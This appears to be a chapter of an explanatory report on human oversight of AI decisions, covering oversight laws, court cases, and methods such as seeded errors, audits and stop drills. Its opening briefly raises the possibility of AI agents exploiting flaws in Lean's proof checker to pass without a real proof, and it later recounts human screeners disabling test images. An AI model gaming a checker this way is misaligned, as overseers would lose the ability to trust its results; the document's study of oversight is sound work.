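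People also had to decide whether to trust the kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents became very good in 2026 at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a flaw instead of finding a real proof, though he has not seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including two that are mathematically proven not to accept a false result, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The Riemann proof passed several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Such second opinions add a lot of evidence because the checkers are unlikely to share the same bug.

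People may contribute very little to a project done mostly by AI agents. When Anthropic had Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, the agents worked for eleven days, and people contributed only the one-line statement of the goal, occasional comments on priorities, and some encouragement. An overseer who can't follow all of that work can still check the statement of the goal thoroughly.

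Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Mathematicians may spend years extracting the ideas from the proof. A formal proof therefore gives people overwhelming evidence that the answer is right but almost no understanding, while a saliency map or a fluent chain of thought can give them a feeling of understanding with little evidence.

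Few other tasks allow such a check, because few have a complete and precise definition of success that people can agree on in advance. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a treatment "medically necessary", and an agent that tidies up a computer has no list of everything its owner would be upset to lose. Software is somewhere in between. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study argued that nobody would need to look at an agent's code if the tests captured exactly what the customer wanted. Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification, as they did for the new Lean checkers. But customers often don't know what they want until they see the result, and ordinary tests try only a sample of the possible inputs.

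Parts of a task may still be checkable when the whole is not. The insurer can use ordinary software to verify that a policy was in force, that the payment matches the approved amount and that no patient file leaves the company. Someone has to write those rules correctly, but only once, and they apply equally to all 30,000 requests. If the rules handled 29 of the 30 steps in each claim, the reviewer would again have 1,000 decisions a week, with almost two and a half minutes for each to consider whether the patient needs the treatment.

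## What do laws that require human oversight achieve?

Some laws require a person to review an AI system's decisions, but they differ in what they demand of that person. A law can require that someone takes part in the decision (presence), that this person understands the system and the case (ability), that they may change the outcome (authority), or that their review improves the outcome (effect). An inspector can confirm presence from a staff list, but to confirm effect they must find out how many mistakes the reviewer stops.

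### What three rules demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

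If "solely" is read literally, any human involvement would be enough to take a decision outside the rule. European data protection regulators therefore say in their guidance that the involvement must be meaningful and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score but would not disclose how it weighted the factors behind it, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court handling the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

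The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A company therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee at the end of the process. However, the ruling concerns how much the score influences the decision, not whether the employee catches wrong scores.

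Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article sets no threshold for this, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

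A stricter rule applies to software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the areas where a false match does the most harm.

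The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that one reason was the late arrival of the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it requires too little of overseers could also say that the delay does not solve the problem.

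California defines human involvement to decide which systems its privacy rules cover. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must tell people about it and in many cases let them opt out. The rules don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved, which means that the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

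| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes | Yes, for the business to be exempt |
| Ability | In regulators' guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | In regulators' guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | Courts look at the system's influence on the decision | An aim, with no threshold | The person must analyse the case, but need not catch any mistakes |

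California's definition is unusual in describing what the reviewer has to do. A doctor who refuses claims without opening the file would not meet it, but the participants in the heart-sound experiment arguably would. They knew what the AI's answer meant, listened to the recording themselves and were free to disagree, yet when the AI was always wrong they did only slightly better than chance.

### Green's case against oversight rules

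The best-known criticism of such laws is Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

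Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Much of his evidence is of the kind already described, on automation bias and on models whose visible workings make errors harder to spot. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He also cites London police officers testing live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were harsher towards black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

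He also argues that the rules do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. Officials who don't trust an algorithm to decide alone should improve it or stop using it, but a reviewer who can't catch its mistakes gives them an excuse to do neither.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change any.

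Even perfect reviewers would not satisfy him in every case. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, and a reviewer who removed every false match would make the surveillance easier to defend.

Green's evidence is weaker on some points than his conclusion suggests. He surveyed what the policies say but did not compare agencies that follow them with agencies that don't. Whether a judge's override was a mistake also depends on what the judge was trying to achieve, though this hardly excuses the racial disparities. The call workers in Allegheny County did correct many wrong scores, as he acknowledges. Article 14 presents oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Oversight in that role can be worth having even if it catches only a third of the errors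 that reach it, provided nobody treats it as the main safeguard.

Green would keep human review but reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The experiments could start with lay people and move on to the staff. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve new surveillance technology. This would be slow and expensive, particularly for a small agency, and some useful tools would arrive late or never. But unlike the three rules above, it would require evidence that oversight works.

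### Repairing the rules

The EDPS accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks organisations can make oversight work. It wants reviewers to have enough time, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and an employer who won't punish them for overriding the system. It also wants outside auditors to check how the reviewers work as well as how the software performs. The EDPS says an organisation should presume that decisions are automated, and add safeguards, if its staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Organisations would then lose much of the advantage of calling a program "decision support".

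Outsiders can't easily tell how heavily staff rely on a system. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. According to Green, some regulators' guidance counts a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a perfect reviewer at the insurer would agree 98 percent of the time, so the 95 percent figure proves nothing by itself, though it is a reason to investigate what the officers do.

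*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether the law can counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, but they see several problems with it.

One problem is that the provision on automation bias addresses only providers. They control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control the workload, the working environment and most of the training, which also affect the bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should still read the article as requiring deployers to act on the causes they control.

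Providers may also treat the duty as a matter of adding a warning to the manual. There is little reason to expect that to be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, telling professionals that their AI might lead them to discriminate made no difference to how closely they followed it. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that warnings may lead overseers to reject good recommendations. A warning, like a manager's memo, can change how readily overseers object without making them better at spotting errors.

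Enforcement is harder still. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. A court would need evidence from many decisions or from an experiment that recreated the reviewer's working conditions, which would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could look at how the organisation set up the review and at time stamps showing how long each decision took.

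Sometimes people don't agree on which decisions were wrong. Suppose a provider says its hiring software is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. This fails the provider's standard, but the deployer may judge that the process was fair given how few people applied, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on a fixed ratio. An overseer who lets the result stand may have shown automation bias or made a defensible decision.

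Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that companies must keep up with what reduces automation bias. They suggest that the best standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to adopt such a costly rule. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper that warns of an "illusion of control" under the Act, similarly proposes stress tests of oversight. On this evidence, the law can require employers to remove some known causes of automation bias, such as impossible workloads, but it can't make people immune to the bias by telling them about it.

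Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR either. A bank could train its staff and give them full authority, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its decisions may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if staff defer to the score on nearly every application.

### Cigna's doctors

Many American states require a doctor to be involved when an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In the refusals that ProPublica reported in 2023, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

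Cigna replied that simple software, not AI, had matched the codes. If the matching was accurate, most of the refusals may have been correct under the terms of the plans, but that accuracy would have come from the software rather than from the doctors who signed them.

Patients could appeal, which is also the protection Article 22 offers when it allows automated decisions. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in its own documents that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. Green objects to rights of appeal in general because they leave it to the people harmed to start the review, and many lack the time or knowledge.

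Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to go ahead. Under their plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken this term if an algorithm made the decision and a doctor merely signed it. A month earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had let contract claims against another insurer, UnitedHealth, proceed on similar grounds. Under its policy documents, clinical staff or doctors were supposed to decide on claims, but the patients alleged that an algorithm had effectively done so.

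These were early rulings, in which judges assume that the patients' allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the rulings don't establish what either company did. But they suggest that a company can create a legal risk for itself by claiming to keep a human in the loop. Both insurers had told customers that medical professionals would make the decisions, and customers who alleged that this hadn't happened could sue.

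Since January 2025, California has also required insurers to have a licensed doctor or other qualified professional decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. A regulator could use time stamps to check for the worst violations, because nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds, but they are less useful for judging a reviewer who spends two minutes on each file.

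### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, instead requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the test results.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. As in California, human involvement lets the employer avoid other obligations, but the city's rules set no standard for how well the human has to perform.

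Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had published an audit. The rest may not have broken the law. Some probably used no tool that it covers, and others may have concluded that it didn't apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. Nobody outside a company can tell why it published no audit, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

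The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible department had received only two in two years. So few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, operators sent most calls about hiring tools to the wrong place.

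The department's review was also a form of oversight, and it found about 6 percent as many possible violations as the state auditors did. Anyone who saw only the department's figures, two complaints and one possibly noncompliant company, would have thought the law was working well.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the force doesn't reach the people inside.

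One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish stresses that automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and that they then had to take over at a very difficult moment.

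The fatal Uber crash in Arizona had a similar aftermath. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

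Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives should have treated a match from such a system as a very weak lead, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the system.

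Elish chose her cases as warnings, so we can't use them to estimate how often people blame the wrong person. It doesn't always happen. In 2023, an Australian royal commission on the Robodebt scheme put most of the responsibility on ministers and senior officials, not on the staff who had passed on the notices. But the commission could compel people to testify and hand over documents, and it reported years after the scheme had ended. After an ordinary mistake at an insurer, the name of the reviewer who approved it is the easiest thing to find.

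A law that requires a competent person with full authority to oversee the system can make it easier for a company to blame that person when something goes wrong. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed the mistake. Disciplining one reviewer costs very little, while an organisation that traces the mistake to its own staffing or software may have to pay to change them.

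### Who gains from apparent oversight?

Vendors gain a way to answer complaints about their product, by pointing to the people who use it. SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions, and the companies in Detroit said that the police had misused the match. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its makers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

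Under the AI Act, a provider can also avoid the high-risk rules for some systems in otherwise high-risk fields if it judges that they pose no significant risk. One exception covers systems that look for patterns in decisions people have already made, if the systems aren't meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider makes this assessment itself, with no authority checking it beforehand, and that the Act doesn't say what the human reviewer has to do.

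Public officials can use human review to defend a controversial system without giving up the benefits they claim for it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. Green writes that when people criticised the algorithm, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Staff who usually follow the algorithm add little protection, but if they often overrule it, the decisions are no longer as objective and precise as the service advertised.

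Legislators also benefit, because they can respond to public worry about AI without deciding which uses to ban or how many mistakes are acceptable. An inspector can enforce the requirement by asking for the overseer's name. Most legislators are probably sincere, since it is natural to assume that a person told to check a machine will catch its mistakes.

The deployer's gain is mainly financial. Reviewing the insurer's 1,000 weekly recommendations takes a full working week at two and a half minutes per claim, but only 20 minutes at Cigna's 1.2 seconds. Both satisfy a law that requires only that a person be present. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) adds that companies tend to penalise the person who overrides the system, since overrides slow down the work they bought it to speed up.

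Penalties for poor oversight could change this calculation if they are large and likely enough. New York's fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, but an employer that publishes an audit showing bias may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so it is cheaper not to publish. But a health insurer that expects to show its time stamps to a court has a reason to pay for the full week.

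## How can the effect of an overseer be measured?

Time stamps can show that a reviewer was too fast to have read the files, but not that a slower reviewer caught anything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can work through a checklist, covering points such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers work and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. Checklists are cheap, but an oversight arrangement can pass one without preventing any harm. Testing costs much more and requires people who know how to run experiments, and the organisation may have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff change.

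### Comparing the AI, the person and the two together

The insurer could randomly split its claims into two groups and show the reviewer the AI's recommendations for only one group. If the software records a recommendation for every claim, the insurer can see what the AI would have decided alone. A panel of doctors would judge the claims from the full files, without knowing which group a claim was in or what the reviewer decided. Without random assignment, reviewers might use the AI mainly for routine claims, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

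Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, suggest two possible criteria for success. One is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The other is that they do no worse than the person would unaided. These can conflict, as the table shows with invented numbers of wrong decisions per 1,000 claims.

| | AI alone | Reviewer alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the reviewer alone? |
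|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 20 | 60 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Failing system | 300 | 60 | 120 | Yes | No |

The heart-sound participants showed the same pattern, doing worse than the AI while it was accurate and worse than unaided people once it deteriorated.

The right criterion depends on how decisions would otherwise be made. If the insurer would otherwise let the AI decide alone and presents the reviewer as a safeguard, the reviewer should improve on the AI's decisions. With the accurate system in the table, patients would get better decisions without the reviewer. If a hospital gives an AI tool to doctors who already make the diagnoses, its patients should be no worse off than before, so the comparison with unaided doctors matters more. That comparison also matters more where the law forbids fully automated decisions.

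Either criterion can be too lenient, because almost anyone can improve on a terrible system and almost any decent system can help someone who is bad at the task. An organisation that is free to choose among all three arrangements should ask for better results than either the person or the AI achieves alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. If the standard is "no worse", the insurer should decide beforehand how much worse would be unacceptable and run a trial big enough to rule that out, because a small trial will often find no significant difference even if there is a large one.

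Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning what the right answer was. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment solves part of this problem. They consider trials in which judges see an AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases.

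Suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to each group. When judges don't see the recommendation, they release 60 people who go on to commit crimes. When they see it, they release 50. Because the assignment was random, about the same number in each group would have committed crimes if released. The judges who saw the recommendation must therefore have detained about ten more of those people, although nobody can say which ones. The same reasoning shows whether they also detained more harmless people. The AI alone is harder to assess because it would have released some people the judges detained, and nobody knows whether those people would have committed crimes. In the researchers' own trial of a pretrial risk assessment, showing it to judges did not make their bail decisions more accurate.

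These experiments can mislead if reviewers know about them and read more carefully than usual. They also need many cases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong decisions from 2 to 1 percent, the insurer would need about 2,300 claims in each group. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for every claim.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases, without the reviewer's knowledge, to measure the catch rate. The longest experience with this method comes from baggage screening, but the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, note that in 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that it was often suggested for people who monitored radar or inspected goods in factories. In 1990 the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve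 the human side of airport security. The agency then developed threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a bomb or a gun to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener reports a threat, the software reveals whether it was a test. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned trials at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila to find out whether the images kept screeners vigilant and could be used to measure each screener's performance.

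Some screeners soon learned to cheat. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), machine operators at two airports had obtained supervisors' passwords. At one airport, operators several times switched the test images off or changed how often they appeared. Once they changed the setting from about one image per 50 bags, at irregular intervals, to exactly one in every three, which let them predict when the next would come. The auditors alerted the local security manager, but the old password still worked when they returned. They advised the FAA not to rely on any of the data until it had proper controls.

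By June 2000 the FAA was about to introduce the images at checkpoints for carry-on bags, as Route Fifty reported in *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The authorities shut the system down immediately after the September 11 attacks. GAO told Congress they were concerned that screeners might mistake the images for real weapons, causing delays and panic. The TSA began switching the system back on in October 2003, so American screeners had worked without these tests for two years when public concern about what they missed was high. The TSA later replaced the 200 existing images with a library of 2,400.

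Today, software typically adds test images to between 1 and 4 percent of bags, and EU rules prescribe extra training for screeners who score too low. But the scores are only useful if they predict how well screeners find real threats. To test this at a European airport, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared 1.2 million responses to test images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags.

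Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than they found of the images. The image scores therefore help identify the better screeners but exaggerate how much screeners catch.

It is less clear whether the images make screeners more vigilant, as their designers hoped. Scores at this airport rose over the four-year study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had just learned to recognize the images.

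Test objects can also be used to compare whole organisations. In 2000, GAO reported that another country's screeners, in a joint programme with the FAA, had detected more than twice as many test objects as American screeners. Staff turnover was much lower in the countries GAO visited, which may partly explain the difference.

### How much can 60 seeded errors show?

Suppose the insurer plants 60 mistakes and the reviewer catches 48, or 80 percent. Some of this result is luck, so the insurer should also calculate a confidence interval. A common formula, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

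[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.78 ± 0.10, or roughly 68 to 88 percent. The insurer can be fairly sure that this reviewer is much better than the nominal one, who catches 2 percent, but can't tell whether the true catch rate is 70 or 85 percent. Narrowing the margin to about 5 points would take around 250 seeded errors.

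Even an overseer with no misses in 60 cases could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5 percent, by the 3/n rule of thumb for clean records.

Comparing individuals takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a rough first indication of who was better. For decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory training, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average. If the insurer spreads 60 seeded errors over ten reviewers, it will learn something about the team but very little about any one member.

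### Why seeded errors may be too easy

The confidence interval allows only for chance, and will be misleading if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their airport and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect of such flaws may be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that threats were easier to spot when they were badly aligned with the other items, but estimated that removing this flaw from every image would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

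The insurer faces a different problem in choosing mistakes for the test. Mistakes that an employee invents will tend to be ones that occur to people, and mistakes copied from past overrides are ones that a reviewer has already caught. A fairer test would include mistakes that reviewers approved and that were discovered only later, for instance through an appeal.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did something similar in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known answers into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and some of those cancers had gone unnoticed when the mammogram was first taken. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after the last planted case, six of them examined all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session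 and missed 12 percent of the same cancers.

Half of the mammograms in the laboratory showed cancer, compared with about 1 percent in the clinic. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27 percent compared with 20, though this could be chance), so they were probably more willing to report something suspicious there. They also knew they were in a study, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tested its radiologists only in the laboratory would have thought they missed less than half as many cancers as they did.

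Planting too many mistakes at once can distort a test run during normal work in the same way. Suppose the reviewer is as skilled as the effective reviewer and uses the threshold that leads to the fewest wrong decisions. With 20 mistakes a week, this reviewer catches 37 percent of them. If the insurer plants 60 more in one week and the reviewer adapts, the catch rate rises to about 59 percent. If the insurer spreads those 60 over twelve weeks, five a week, the rate rises only to about 41 percent.

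The insurer might want to keep planting mistakes, because planted mistakes make the reviewer more willing to object. But the measured catch rate would then apply only while it did so. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only test threats may assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no test image. They therefore recommend covert tests with real objects as well.

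### Keeping test cases from doing harm

A seeded error that the reviewer misses must not affect a real patient. Evans and colleagues gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and made sure none could receive an official diagnosis. If a radiologist tried to file a report of an abnormal result, the researchers revealed that the case was a test. The hospital's ethics board had approved the study, and the radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted.

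The insurer could likewise invent patients, or copy old claims and change the names. Its software should stop every test case after the review, whatever the reviewer decides, so that no clinic receives a payment or a refusal. The insurer also has to remove the test cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to train the AI. Reviewers should know that tests take place, and someone who gains nothing from a good result should keep the list of test cases.

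*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a version of this method called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation provides deliberately misleading information to check whether its reviewers' input is meaningful.

### Auditing overrides and approvals

Seeded errors show how a reviewer handles artificial cases, so the insurer should also check what happened to real ones. Someone has to find out whether the overrides were right, not just count them, because the nominal reviewer overrides about as many recommendations as a perfect reviewer would if the system made only five mistakes in 1,000 cases.

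The insurer can find out whether the reviewer does better than the AI alone by examining only the overrides, because the results differ only where the reviewer overrides. The effective reviewer makes 49 mistaken overrides and 16 correct ones. If overrides are final and all mistakes are equally bad, the AI alone would do better.

To estimate the catch rate, the insurer also has to check approvals. In ten weeks, the effective reviewer correctly overrides about 160 recommendations and approves 9,350. Suppose a second doctor re-examines 1,000 random approvals and finds four mistakes. This suggests that the reviewer missed about 37 mistakes among all 9,350 and caught about 81 percent of the total. Because the estimate rests on only four mistakes, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate runs from about 63 to 94 percent. The audit is less precise than a test with 60 seeded errors and takes far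 more work, but it measures how well the reviewer catches real mistakes.

The second doctor should not see the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, since either could mislead that doctor too. Later outcomes are an even more independent check. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 1,760 screening observations in which an AI system was the first reader and a radiologist the second. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of them. The AI had also missed the cancer in 32 of these cases, but in the other 13 it had correctly flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the warning. Counting overrides as a sign of independent judgment would have counted these 13 errors in the radiologists' favour.

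Outcomes can also be misleading. A patient may recover without a treatment that the insurer should have paid for, and another may die after a sound decision. Having reviewers record their reasons, as the ICO recommends, helps an auditor distinguish good judgment from luck.

The sample should also include different types of outcome, as the EDPS recommends. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weighed the profiles and answers of successful candidates but rejected low-scoring ones with a click. An auditor who looked only at the people hired would have concluded that the managers reviewed applications properly.

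### How much time does each case get?

The time available per case is quick to calculate and can rule out some claims about oversight. A reviewer with 1,000 cases in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each.

Reviewers have less time than this in practice, because they take breaks and spend longer on difficult cases. If each of the effective reviewer's 65 overrides takes ten minutes, the other 935 cases get less than two minutes each, even without breaks. The insurer should compare this with the time a careful doctor needs. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, one person can review 400 cases a week, and the insurer needs two and a half reviewers or a good way to choose which cases to skip.

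Systems that seem equally good can differ a lot in how many cases need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76 percent, one needed human review in 39.2 percent of cases and the other in 29.6 percent. If each review took six minutes, that would be about 39 and 30 hours of work per 1,000 cases. Such a gap could arise if one system is better at signalling which of its answers are doubtful.

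An average review time can hide how reviewers divide their time. An average of 2.4 minutes could mean that a reviewer spends about that long on every case, or ten seconds on each of 900 cases and 22.5 minutes on each of the other 100. The second pattern may be sensible if the 900 are trivial, but the insurer should test this by planting some mistakes among them.

The timing of a case within a reviewer's shift also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threat images after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2 percent at first, but the decline then accelerated. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

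Having enough time does not prove that the reviewer used it well. A file can stay open while the reviewer does something else, and the heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. The calculation can therefore expose impossible workloads, but it can't confirm that a reasonable workload leads to good reviews.

### Unannounced stop drills

A supervisor who can halt the system may never have had to. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a system "in a safe state". Pressing the button once shows that it works, but in an emergency someone must also notice the problem, decide that it is serious and reach a person who is allowed to press it. An unannounced drill tests all these steps.

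Suppose the insurer's system decides 25 claims an hour by itself, and a drill simulates a fault that makes it refuse far too many. The fault begins at 9:00. The supervisor notices at 11:00 and gets a manager's permission to stop the system at 11:40. The last automatic refusal goes out at 11:50. In a real emergency, the system would have decided about 70 claims in those 170 minutes. If the insurer had measured from when the manager gave permission, it would have recorded a response time of only ten minutes.

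Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping the agents. In the AISI exercise, noticing took three days and stopping the agents then took about an hour, so a faster stop button would have made almost no difference.

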